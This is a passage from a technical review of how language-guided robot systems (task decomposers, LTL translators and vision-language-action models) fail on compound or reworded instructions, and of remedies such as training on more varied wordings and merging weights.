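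DeComplex scored 0.94 out of 1 at identifying tasks and 0.95 at labelling how they depend on one another. Yet it got the whole tree of tasks and dependencies right for only 62% of the complex instructions, which contained 3.7 tasks on average. If the two scores were the chances of getting each task and its label right, multiplying them across 3.7 tasks would predict about 66%. This is only a rough check, because they are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error. The test involved no robot movement, so every failure was a failure to understand the instruction. Pramanick and colleagues found that most of the gap between the two scores and the 62% came from misidentifying a single task, especially in instructions with more than five tasks. The test set had fewer than 40 instructions, but an older rule-based method got only 35% of the same trees right.

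### Lang2LTL: separating the places from the structure

Liu, Yang and colleagues built Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands in three stages. For example, someone might tell a drone to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank.

1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places, which are "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system converts each phrase into an embedding and matches it to the most similar entry in a map database. Here the matches are a Walmart and a Chase bank, which it replaces with A and B.
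3. A fine-tuned language model translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into F A ∧ (¬A U B). The system then puts the two places back into the formula.

As with Hsiung and colleagues' placeholders for objects, the last stage never has to handle a name, so it can learn from commands about any city.

Liu and colleagues also defined five ways a command can be new, which are useful for judging other studies. The examples below are simplified.

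| Type of novelty | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Go to the bank | Visit the bank |
| Substitution | Go to the bank; avoid the shop | Go to the shop |
| Vocabulary shift | Go to the bank, with no mention of the shop anywhere | Go to the shop |
| New instance of a known pattern | Visit A, then B | Visit A, then B, then C |
| New pattern | No commands that limit the number of visits | Visit A at most twice |

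A high score on paraphrases does not indicate accuracy on the last two rows, which test new sentence structures. Most earlier studies tested only paraphrases. Lang2LTL's fine-tuned translators did best on paraphrases but lost the most accuracy on new formulas. When the whole pattern was new, only GPT-3 and GPT-4, prompted without fine-tuning, achieved meaningful accuracy, and mostly on formulas that were short or shared parts with known patterns. The fine-tuned models' most common error was to produce a valid formula that matched none of the known patterns.

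The complete system translated 81.8% of commands correctly in 21 cities absent from its training. The researchers made these commands by inserting place descriptions into sentences from their own collection, so the sentence structures weren't new. On two sets of crowdsourced commands from earlier studies, the system scored 49% and 78% without further training.

For trials on Spot, a four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues trained the translator further on 120,000 commands that each joined two simpler ones. They then tested the robot in two indoor spaces with eight landmarks each, and the system correctly translated 52 of the 58 commands they list. Twelve of these were impossible, such as a command not to go to the desk before the bookshelf or to the bookshelf before the desk, and the planning program correctly refused to start. A practical advantage of a formal goal is that the program can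 prove when no plan will work.

The six failures show how closely the translator followed its training. It handled "at least five times" but not "at least six times". It could translate a minimum or a maximum number of visits, but not both in the same command, as in "at least 2 times and at most 5 times".

The published comparison is slightly unfair to Code as Policies, which writes a program instead of a formula. Liu and colleagues report that it handled 23 of the 52 commands that Lang2LTL had translated correctly. That count excludes the six commands Lang2LTL got wrong, and Code as Policies succeeded on two of those, including "at least six times". Lang2LTL still has a large lead over all 58 commands, with 52 correct to about 25.

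### When the translator also has to identify the objects

Translators often score close to 100% on older LTL benchmarks, but many of those benchmarks supply the object that each phrase refers to. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, which tests the whole process and scores each stage separately. It covers search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse. One warehouse request mentions a "long chair" and a "glass for alcoholic beverage", which the translator has to identify as `bench` and `wine_glass`. The table gives the best result for each stage, in percent.

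| What the system had to get right | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula's structure, with placeholders supplied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The action and object for a single phrase | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| The actions and objects for every phrase in a sentence | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| The complete formula, starting from the sentence | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

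The translators had more trouble with the objects than with the sentence structure. But the perfect scores come from sentences based on only 43 templates, so they don't show that translators can handle every sentence structure.

The end-to-end scores in the last row are unreliable. A complete formula should be right only if every phrase in it is right, yet the warehouse score rises from 13.0% to 46.2%. The figures in the last row nearly match those from another test in the study, which checks a formula against one sequence of events that should satisfy it and one that shouldn't. A formula with the wrong object can pass that test if the error doesn't change the result for either sequence. If the last row was scored this way, the true end-to-end accuracy is probably lower.

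Lang2LTL matched 98% of phrases to the right place, but GPT-4 had written most of those phrases from the same map entries that the system then searched. A phrase such as "Chinese cafe on South King Street" shares its key words with the map entry, while "long chair" shares none with `bench`. VLTL-Bench's matching test also used only small or old models, the newest being GPT-4.1-mini, so current models may do much better. Even so, English and colleagues show that a system can score well on translating structure and still be seriously weak at identifying objects.

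### Requests about many objects

To follow the instruction "Put the clothes from the floor in the drawer", a robot has to handle each piece of clothing separately. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) splits such requests before planning any actions. A language model reduces the request to a search term, "clothes", and a vision system returns a list of matching objects in the room. A high-level planner then writes a separate subtask for each object, such as picking up the shirt and putting it in the drawer. A low-level planner turns each subtask into actions such as `move_to`, `pick_up` and `put`.

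The researchers scored the written plans without running them, so physical errors couldn't affect the results. They used 200 requests for each plan length from 2 to 16 steps. Moving one object takes four steps. Without the split, GPT-4.1 handled plans of up to 12 steps, but at 16 steps only 39% of its plans were entirely correct, partly because it made up object names. HELP's accuracy fell only slightly over the same range, even with much weaker models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. A plan counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference plan, so the scoring may have rejected plans that move the right objects in a different order.

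Korchemnyi and colleagues also tested the low-level planner on its own. With the model Vicuna, it planned 88% of single moves correctly but only 34% of requests for two moves. If errors on the two moves were independent, it would have planned 77% of these requests correctly, so combining the moves caused additional errors. With Mistral, a model of the same size, it planned 87% of single moves and 74% of two-move requests correctly, close to the 76% expected from independent errors. The extra difficulty of a compound request therefore depends on the model, and splitting requests should help most with a model like Vicuna.

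On a physical robot in a mock apartment, HELP completed 12 of 15 tasks. The others failed when the robot couldn't find an object, missed its grasp or dropped what it was carrying. A better plan would not have prevented these failures, because the robot couldn't replan after a failed action.

### VLAs and unseen combinations

Researchers can make a new task for a VLA by recombining tasks from its training data. For example, *LIBERO* has one task with alphabet soup and tomato sauce, and another with orange juice. *Do What You Say* (2025) combines them into "put both the orange juice and the tomato sauce in the basket". The number of such tasks in that study ranges from 2 to 13, depending on the training set.

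Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, tested the simplest kind of recombination, in which the robot picks up a coloured cube and places it on a coloured plate. Four cubes and four plates give 16 combinations. The demonstrations covered only the four in which the colours match, so they included every cube and every plate but never, for example, the yellow cube going to the green plate. After standard fine-tuning, three VLAs (π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) succeeded in at least 98.8% of attempts with the trained combinations, but in only 1.1% to 8.4% of attempts with the other 12.

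Accumulated error can't explain this, because the robots almost never failed at the trained combinations, which have the same number of steps. A robot that picked up the right cube and then chose a plate at random would succeed a quarter of the time. The robots scored far below that on new combinations, which suggests that they tended to repeat the ones they had practised. On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with trained combinations and 9 of 60 with new ones. In one example, it picked up the blue cube as asked but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

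Giving the robot one step at a time helped only a little. Yang and colleagues trained versions of the models on separate picking and placing segments, then gave them the two steps in sequence. Success on new combinations rose to between 12.7% and 25.7%. The remaining failures probably came from a vision shortcut. In the demonstrations, a robot holding a yellow cube always went to the yellow plate, so the models could choose the plate from the image and ignore the instruction. The researchers' own training method, which pairs familiar images with changed instructions, reached 64% to 84% with the same demonstrations, so the robots could learn most of the necessary movements from that data.

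Two other studies give similar explanations. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to visual shortcuts. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng, 2026) describes VLAs as overfitted to particular patterns of behaviour.

An instruction involving a cube and a plate still has a single goal. Xu and colleagues tested requests with several goals, using a physical robot and two tasks: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and placing an object on a container. π0.5 and the researchers' own model each succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task separately. The researchers then asked for both tasks, either in two consecutive instructions or in a single long prompt. All the objects were familiar.

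Both models did well when given the instructions separately, even with new wording. When one prompt contained both tasks, the researchers' model still did well, but π0.5 almost always failed. It typically kept putting objects into the storage box, including those meant for the second task, and never moved on to that task. Two tasks that each succeed 80% of the time should both succeed about 64% of the time, so accumulated error can't explain π0.5's failure rate.

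This is a strong design because the robot has to make the same movements in both conditions. But giving the instructions separately also signals when to start the next task. With a single prompt, the robot has to work out what it has already done, which is difficult for a model without a long memory. π0.5 may have misread the sentence, lost track of its progress, or both.

Even if a planner issues every step in the right order, the steps can fail when run in sequence. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports that, from carefully chosen starting states, VLA skills picked up an object in 28 of 29 attempts, moved to a place in 27 of 35 and placed an object on a surface in all 6. Multiplying the rates for moving, picking up, moving again and placing gives about 57%. Yet when an agent chained these skills in ten simulated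 household tasks, almost no attempt achieved the full goal.

Those tasks often needed more than four steps, and the two tests judged success differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the study also found that the same trained skills became unreliable when they had to start from wherever the previous skill had left the robot. A robot that stops slightly too far from the table has completed its move, but the next grasp may fail. Because such errors aren't independent, multiplying success rates from isolated tests overestimates the success rate for the whole task.

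## Why does a small change of wording lead to the wrong goal?

Rewording an instruction can't mislead a robot that ignores it and infers the task from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 has to use the instruction, and some paraphrases lead it to the wrong goal. One likely reason is that robot training data contain very little language.

### How few words robots learn from

In *Let's Talk About Language!* (2025), Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues measured the variety of instructions in robot data sets, and extended the work in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026). They counted the different instructions and the different words. They also divided the text's original size by its compressed size, which gives a higher number for repetitive text. They then converted the instructions into embeddings and counted the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation.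 The first five data sets in the table are common in VLA research, and the last two come from projects that paid more attention to language.

| Data set | Instructions | Different instructions | Different words | Compression ratio | Embedding directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 | 118 | 33 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 | 159 | 42 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 | 135 | 34 |
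| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 | 57 | 86 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 | 65 | 125 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 | 1,631 | 5 | 148 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 | 6 | 159 |

Some repetition is inevitable, because data sets such as LIBERO contain many demonstrations of each task. But RT-1, a large set of demonstrations in kitchen-like settings, uses only 49 words. Its robot often picks up a banana but never moves one, so the noun is enough to predict the verb.

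Negations and conditions appear in under 2% of instructions, and even that figure is too high. In BRIDGE, the automatic search counted annotators' remarks such as "video frames not showing" as negations and typing errors such as "the middle if the table" as conditions.

Wanna and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword the ten LIBERO-Long instructions, steering it away from the usual verbs, nouns and sentence patterns. OpenVLA's success fell from 66% to 32%. One new version mostly moved a phrase to the front: "In the basket, place both the cream cheese and the butter." This shows that the model handles unfamiliar sentences badly, but not that narrow training language is the cause. Testing that would require training the same model on more varied sentences, and Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

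Using one fixed name per object, such as LIBERO-Goal's "stove", could cause the problem. Suppose one network links "stove" with cooking surfaces, while another links it only with certain movements. Both can reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, so training does not favour the first. They differ only when someone says "hob", which the second network has not linked with any movements. If the demonstrations had used "stove", "hob" and "cooker" interchangeably, the network would have had to produce the same movements for all three. Fixed naming could explain why π0.5 failed on "hot plate" in the tests by Watts and Cui.

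Similar wording doesn't fully explain which wrong task a robot carries out, though. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) studied altered LIBERO-Goal instructions that led a robot to carry out one of its other trained tasks. Similarity of wording identified that task in 22 of 45 cases, while a readout of the network's internal state identified it in 34.

### Do the predicted movements still reflect the right task?

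In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* (August 2026), Yin and Zhang argue that VLAs usually extract the right task from a paraphrase but then fail to act on it. They studied VLA-Adapter, SmolVLA and π0.5.

Their first test compares predicted movements without running the robot. They gave a model a LIBERO-Goal image and a paraphrase, and recorded the short series of actions it predicted. They then gave it the same image with each of the ten canonical instructions. To compare two predictions a and b, they subtracted an average action μ from each, scaled the results to length 1, and measured the distance between them:

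D(a, b) = ‖ā − b̄‖, where ā = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

The paraphrase passes if the nearest of the ten canonical predictions is for the right task. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The table also gives success rates for the same ten tasks, with canonical instructions and with one handwritten paraphrase of each instruction.

| Model | Nearest prediction is the right task | Success, canonical | Success, paraphrase |
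|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5% | 94% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 51.6% | 92% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 94.1% | 96% | 90% |

SmolVLA fits the argument well. Half of its predictions are closest to the right task, yet it almost never completes that task. For the other two models, a simpler possible explanation is that they interpret most paraphrases correctly and fail on the ones they misinterpret. If VLA-Adapter succeeded at its canonical rate whenever its prediction was closest to the right task, and never otherwise, it would succeed 63% of the time (0.675 × 0.94). The same calculation gives 90% for π0.5. Both figures are close to the measured rates.

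The handwritten paraphrases, such as "switch the stove on" and "lay the bowl down onto the plate", are also fairly easy. They keep nearly all the object names, and in LIBERO-Para, renaming objects hurt performance the most.

### Intervening inside VLA-Adapter

VLA-Adapter suits this kind of study because its parts are separate. A pretrained vision-language model called Qwen turns the instruction and an image into lists of numbers called features. A 24-block policy then uses these features, other visual input and the robot's state to produce movements.

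Yin and Zhang ran the model on a paraphrase and, just before the last block, replaced only Qwen's features with those from the canonical instruction. The swap removed 96.8% of the difference in predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%. Features from a different task shifted the movements towards that task.

They take the swap as proof that the paraphrase's features still contain the right task. But the swap replaced those features with ones from the canonical instruction, which already contained the right answer. It would have worked just as well if the paraphrase's features had contained nothing useful. The swap does show that the rest of the model could do the task, so the failure must have come through the paraphrase's features.

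Two further tests are better evidence, because they add no information from the canonical instruction. Qwen reads the instruction together with the current camera image, so its features for the same sentence change as the scene changes. In the first test, Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image, while the policy still received the real scene separately. Success on the full LIBERO-Para benchmark rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. In the second, they used a fixed natural image and success rose by only 7.2 points, so the choice of image matters. In the additional successes, the paraphrase must have supplied enough information about the task, and the changing image had interfered with that information.

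In the other test, Yin and Zhang looked for shifts in an instruction's features that rewording causes across many tasks, then removed them. Using eight of the ten tasks, they found 32 directions that consistently separated paraphrases from canonical instructions. They deleted the components along those directions from the features of the remaining two tasks, and repeated the procedure until they had held out every task once. The gap between the actions for paraphrased and canonical instructions fell from 0.436 to 0.228, while deleting 32 random directions left it at 0.439. In 20 simulated attempts, success rose from 55% to 90%.

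This is the strongest evidence that the signal still contained the instruction's meaning, since deleting part of a signal can't add a task that was missing from it. However, there were only 20 attempts, and the tasks share objects, so a shift learned from one instruction about the stove may carry over to another.

These interventions apply to VLA-Adapter, where nearly all the task information passes through one point. Replacing the features at any single layer removed at most 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, the other two models. No model met all three conditions that Yin and Zhang had set in advance for identifying a breaking point common to all architectures.

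### Rebuilding the models to test the diagnosis

If the changing image disturbs the meaning of the words, a model that encodes the words separately should handle paraphrases better. Yin and Zhang encoded the instruction with T5, a text-only language model whose weights they kept fixed. In the redesigned VLA-Adapter, T5 receives the real instruction, while Qwen receives the image and a fixed sentence, "perform the task". The policy learns from scratch to combine the two models' outputs, using only canonical instructions. In SmolVLA, the T5 features enter earlier, where the original model combines words and images. π0.5 still receives its normal instruction, with the T5 features added.

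| Model | LIBERO-Para, original | LIBERO-Para, redesigned | Canonical, original | Canonical, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8% | 70.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| SmolVLA | 4.5% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| π0.5 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 93.0% | 91.0% |

Simply adding T5 to VLA-Adapter, while still sending the real instruction to Qwen, gave a success rate of only 47.3%. To find out why, Yin and Zhang sent different instructions to the two encoders. A wrong instruction to Qwen cut success to 5.1%, but a wrong instruction to T5 cut it only to 44.0%. The policy relied mostly on Qwen's output, even though T5's signal was more stable.

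The gain for π0.5 was 2 points. Doubling the training raised canonical success to 96.0% but left LIBERO-Para success at 75.8%. In the conflict test, π0.5 succeeded 2.9% of the time when its own language model received the wrong instruction and 74.0% when T5 received it, so π0.5 hardly used T5. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about why π0.5 still fails on a quarter of the paraphrases.

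The larger gains don't fully confirm the diagnosis either, because T5 has its own representations of words. VLA-Adapter may have improved because the image no longer interfered, or because T5 handles synonyms better than Qwen. Yin and Zhang report 46.82% success for a control that replaces T5 with Qwen-VL. But they report the same figure for the original model and for a version with extra parameters and no additional language model. Separately trained models are unlikely to match so exactly, so the control needs repeating.

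Yin and Zhang made a clearer comparison with ParaVLA, a small model they built from scratch. It encodes words with T5 and images with a separate vision model, and combines them only when it generates actions. It scored 92% with canonical instructions and 91% with the handwritten paraphrases. When they replaced T5 with the language part of SmolVLM, it scored 85% with canonical instructions and 41% with the paraphrases. So encoding words and images separately isn't enough to make a model handle paraphrases well, and the choice of language encoder matters a great deal.

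Even ParaVLA scored only 72.5% on the full LIBERO-Para benchmark. Its T5 encoder stayed frozen during training and received no images, so neither forgetting nor interference from the image can explain the remaining loss. Perhaps the action module learned to respond to T5's features for "stove" but responds differently to the similar features for "cooktop".

A small trial on a physical arm adds little evidence. The redesigned VLA-Adapter succeeded in 50% of attempts with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases, but the original failed every attempt with both kinds of instruction, so its failures weren't specific to rewording.

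### When during a task do the words matter?

A robot receives the same instruction throughout an attempt, but it may need it more at some moments than at others. Once it has grasped the right bowl, for instance, vision can guide much of the lifting. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Does Language Matter?* by translating LIBERO's English instructions into nine other languages. A translation is an extreme paraphrase that changes almost every word but keeps the goal.

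The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent, with the translated results averaged over the nine languages. For comparison, it includes results from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something".

| LIBERO suite | English | Translated | "Do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 70.6 | 47.8 |
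| Object | 98.8 | 72.5 | 56.2 |
| Goal | 97.6 | 13.7 | 10.8 |
| Long | 93.4 | 73.0 | 72.8 |

On LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long, a translated instruction helped π0.5 little more than an empty command. π0.5 scored high on LIBERO-Long because the scenes reveal the task, so its average loss of about 39 points across all four suites understates how badly it handled the translations. OpenVLA-OFT's score also fell, to 11.0% on LIBERO-Goal.

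To find the moments when language matters, Dong and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in the model's input would change its next action. For each time step t, they compared the average sensitivity to the words with the average sensitivity to the image:

r_t = g_t(language) / (g_t(image) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio varied greatly during a task. It tended to be high at the steps where a translation changed the model's internal state most, and these steps were similar across languages.

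They then tested whether these steps affect success. At each step it corrects, their method moves the model's internal state towards the average of the five most similar states from recordings with English instructions. Correcting only the more language-sensitive half of the steps raised π0.5's average success with translated instructions from 57.5% to 81.1%. Correcting every step did no better, at 80.5%, and correcting a random half gave only 65.4%.

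Failures often begin when the robot chooses where to go. Dong and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and recorded the first action that went irrecoverably wrong. That action was moving to the target in 53 attempts, grasping in 18, and placing the object in 10. Recording only the first such action favours early ones, since a robot has to reach an object before it can grasp or place it. For synonyms of landmarks, *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) locates the weakness later, after the robot has chosen its object.

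### Lost meaning or misused meaning?

Two main explanations have been proposed for how narrow training affects the network. The first is that robot training erases word meanings, so the model no longer represents a hob as a kind of stove. *MAPS* (2025), reviewing earlier work, attributes much of VLAs' poor generalisation to such forgetting. According to Kadam and Parsa, it can begin when an untrained action module is attached to a pretrained model and damages what the model has learned about meaning. The second explanation is that the model retains the meanings, but the action module responds properly only to the exact features it encountered in training.

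| Test | Prediction if the meaning is lost | Prediction if the meaning survives but is misused |
|---|---|---|
| Read the internal state after a paraphrase | It doesn't reveal the right task | It reveals the right task even when the robot fails |
| Keep the language model's weights fixed during robot training | Paraphrases should cause much less trouble | Paraphrases should still cause trouble |
| Delete traces of wording from the features | No improvement | Success rises |

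Robot training erases some abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data alone and retested it on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. Its score fell from 88.9% to 0.04%. Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The result doesn't show whether the word "stove" still helps the model find the stove when it chooses a movement.

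To avoid that problem, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, had the robot answer by placing a cube on one of two pictures, so guessing gives at most 50%. OpenVLA chose the right colour 89% of the time, but scored 50% on celebrities and 52% on living things. Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from, scored 96% on colours, 99% on celebrities and 82% on living things in a text version of the test. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) also found that OpenVLA retained its knowledge of colour, and suggests that this is because colours are useful in robot training. By the same reasoning, a model might lose synonyms that never appear in its robot training data.

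But Kachaev and colleagues also found that the models could contain the right answer without acting on it. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' internal states. For π0, the best classifier was right 65.0% of the time in the vision-language part and 55.4% in the action module, so some information survived but weakened on its way to the movement. However, choosing the best of many layers inflates both figures, and the questions tested general knowledge about pictures, not synonyms.

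Poor question answering also doesn't reliably predict trouble with reworded instructions. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports low scores for π0.5 on most visual question-answering tests, yet π0.5 handles paraphrased instructions better than most VLAs.

Freezing the language model's weights tests more directly whether forgetting during fine-tuning causes these failures. SmolVLA's language weights stay fixed during robot training, so training can't have erased any meaning from them, but it scored only 4.5% on LIBERO-Para. Kim and colleagues' frozen π0.5 also succeeded only half as often with paraphrased instructions as with the canonical ones. This kind of failure can therefore occur without forgetting, although a small language model may have represented some synonyms poorly from the start.

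The translated instructions also test whether a model lacks the meaning or fails to use it. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so the correction by Dong and colleagues can find English states for the right task only if the translated instruction has left some trace of that task in the model's internal states. The correction raised π0.5's success from 13.7% to 57.4%, so the meaning must often have been present but unused. OpenVLA-OFT's success barely changed, from 11.0% to 12.7%. Its internal states may have contained no usable trace of the translated task, or the correction may have suited this model badly. Even if the meaning was missing, robot training may not have erased it, because OpenVLA-OFT's language model, Llama 2, learned mostly from English text.

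Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions from LIBERO-Long recordings and measured how much the internal representation changed and how much the change affected the predicted action. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction, such as left to right, changed the representation little but had a large effect on the action. Replacing a noun with an object absent from the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This could mean the action module makes little use of noun meanings, or it could be because LIBERO-Long scenes often make the nouns unnecessary. The π0.5 results are less certain because the fast approximation used for the full layer-by-layer results did not agree with exact measurements.

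When a paraphrase changes the verb or grammar but keeps the object names, the better explanation for failure is that the model keeps the meaning but misuses it. The evidence is strongest for VLA-Adapter, where deleting traces of wording restored most of the lost success. It is still unclear whether this explanation holds for renamed objects, which cause the most failures. LIBERO-Para has 259 sentences that change only an object's name. Repeating the retrieval and deletion tests on them would show whether the right object is still present in the features when the robot goes to the wrong one.

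## What reduces these failures?

Robot data sets usually pair each task with one standard sentence, so the most direct remedy is to write more sentences for each task. Other remedies change what the model is rewarded for during training, restore some of its original weights, or leave it unchanged and process the instruction before the model receives it. None of these remedies can help when an instruction fits several goals equally well, so the robot then has to ask which one the user means.

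### Training on more wordings

New wordings cost much less than new demonstrations because the recorded movements stay the same. An early method, DIAL, added them to recordings from a kitchen robot at Google. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, started with 80,000 demonstrations that operators had recorded in response to 551 fixed commands. DIAL has three steps:

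1. Crowdworkers look at the first and last camera images of 2,800 demonstrations and write down how someone might have asked for the change. The researchers fine-tune CLIP on these descriptions, so that it can score how well a sentence fits a pair of images.
2. CLIP compares the 80,000 demonstrations with 18,719 candidate sentences from the crowdworkers and GPT-3. A sentence becomes a new label for a demonstration if CLIP gives it a probability of at least 20%, which produces 38,516 new labels.
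3. The robot's policy trains on the old and new labels together.

The researchers then tested 60 instructions that were not in the training data. Success rose from 42.5% to 60.0%, but most of the gain came from instructions about location, such as "raise the left most can". On rephrasings of trained commands, success rose only from 60.0% to 66.7%. Those percentages suggest about 15 attempts, so the gain would be one extra success. DIAL is therefore better evidence that extra labels can teach a robot new descriptions than that they make it less sensitive to paraphrase.

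Careless paraphrases can also do harm. When Xiao and colleagues replaced words with synonyms from a fixed list, without checking them against the images, success on rephrased commands fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. Human judges found only 68.8% of DIAL's own labels accurate. A stricter cutoff raised accuracy to 76.0% but left fewer than half as many labels, and overall success was slightly lower, at 56.3%. Because CLIP is given only the first and last images, it can't detect whether the robot did something carefully or in a particular order.

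Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) isolate the effect of variety better in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned an open robot model called Cosmos3 on LIBERO demonstrations, with half the instructions in English and half in machine-written Greek. One version of the model was trained on a single Greek sentence per task and another on seven. The share of Greek was the same in both, so only the variety differed. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on LIBERO-Goal, using new Greek sentences from a different language model.

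With one sentence per task, the new wording lowered success by an average of 23.3 percentage points across the three runs (30.8, 24.8 and 14.4). With seven sentences per task, the average loss was 12.3 points (12.4, 11.2 and 13.4). The extra Greek sentences lowered success in English by 3.6 points.

Every loss in the first group is larger than every loss in the second, but with only three runs in each group, chance alone would separate them this completely one time in ten. Each run had to be compared with itself because success on the Greek sentences used in training ranged from 48.6% to 80.2% across three runs of the single-sentence version. English success varied by one point.

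Most of the remaining failures with Greek instructions came from misunderstanding the instruction. In one run of the single-sentence version, Kirouane and colleagues checked all ten LIBERO-Goal predicates at the end of each attempt. The robot had completed a different task in 82% of the failures with Greek instructions and in none of the failures with English ones.

It is unclear how much seven wordings would help in English. The single-sentence version lost only 4.7 points when the researchers replaced nouns in seven of the ten English instructions with synonyms such as "hob" for "stove", which left little room for improvement. Most models in LIBERO-Para lost far more when an object was renamed. Cosmos3's language part, an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, stayed frozen during fine-tuning, which may have protected its knowledge of synonyms. When the researchers unfroze it, Greek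 success fell to between 13.4% and 29.8%. The English test was also much smaller, with ten rewordings compared with LIBERO-Para's 4,092.

*In-Context VLA* (2026) describes a model that receives extra text about the scene, and compares training with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 templates for wording that text. Success with the original instructions levelled off almost immediately, but success with new paraphrases and synonyms kept rising until about 24 templates. A developer who tested only the original wording would have stopped adding templates too early. The figure of 24 may not apply to other systems, because the templates vary the added text and not just the user's instruction.

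A model trained on many wordings can still be very sensitive to wording. Watts and Cui estimate that training on rephrasings improved their π0 model's success on natural requests by a relative 20%, but the same model's success rate changed by 61 percentage points when they added or removed the word "purple".

### Describing the same movement at several levels

A robot trained on many phrasings of a request for a fruit bowl may still fail to follow "lift the apple". Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, therefore labelled the same simulated demonstrations at three levels: the whole task, such as moving an apple and a banana from a cabinet to a bowl; a subtask, such as moving the apple; and a single movement, such as lifting it.

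They also wrote four descriptions of each piece: one of how the arm moves, one of where the object ends up, one phrased as a terse command and one as a casual request. The casual request for moving the apple was "Take the apple out of the cabinet and pop it into the bowl."

The researchers needed no new demonstrations because a program found the single movements in the robot's existing records. It identified a grasp by the gripper closing and a lift by the arm rising. The program produced 27,113 segments from 4,100 kitchen recordings, and a language model described them. The researchers checked the object named in 50 of these descriptions and agreed with 48.

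They then trained versions of π0.5 on different sets of labels, for the same number of steps, and tested them on ten kitchen tasks with two to four subtasks each. A large model planned each task and sent the robot one subtask at a time, and the researchers compared three such planners. To test rewording, they had one planner, Fable 5, rephrase all the plans, including its own. For example, "Open up the cabinet" became "Grasp the cabinet door handles and swing the doors open." The table shows success rates in percent, first with the planner's own wording and then with the rephrased version.

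| Labels used in training | Plans from Opus 5 | Plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plans from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks only | 34.6 → 33.3 | 32.5 → 32.9 | 39.2 → 35.0 |
| Three levels | 41.3 → 40.8 | 40.0 → 38.8 | 44.6 → 40.0 |
| Four styles | 37.1 → 36.3 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 41.7 → 40.8 |
| Three levels and four styles | 48.8 → 47.1 | 46.7 → 45.4 | 49.2 → 48.3 |

With the original wording, the richest labels raised success by 10 to 14 points. The evidence on rewording is weaker, because even the version with subtask labels lost at most 4.2 points when instructions were rephrased. Each figure comes from 240 attempts with a single trained model, so chance could explain the difference between losing 4.2 points and losing 0.9. The test tasks also appeared in training, though in other kitchens. The experiment shows that richer labels help a robot carry out a planner's steps, but it provides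 little evidence about unfamiliar words.

The lowest level of labels had a clearer effect on small corrections. The version of the robot trained only on subtask labels moved its arm down when told to in 11.1% of attempts, compared with 77.8% for the version trained on all three levels. A planner could use such commands to correct a slightly misplaced grasp, although this test measured only the direction of movement.

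### Keeping some of the original weights

Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can erase abilities that a model already had. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, restore some of them by averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_before + α·θ_after

With α = 0.75, a weight that changed from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.5. The merged model runs as fast as the original.

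The researchers taught a physical arm to wipe a whiteboard, using about 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a rack, using about 100, all from a single setting. When they changed the objects, background and camera angle, models fine-tuned with ordinary methods succeeded in roughly 30% to 50% of attempts. The merged models succeeded in close to 80% with the whiteboard and more than 60% with the plates. They also did about as well as the original model on 44 other tasks.

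If α is too low, the robot hardly learns the new task, so Yadav and colleagues tuned it in one new scene and used the best value in the others. The method helped more when the original model had learned from more varied data.

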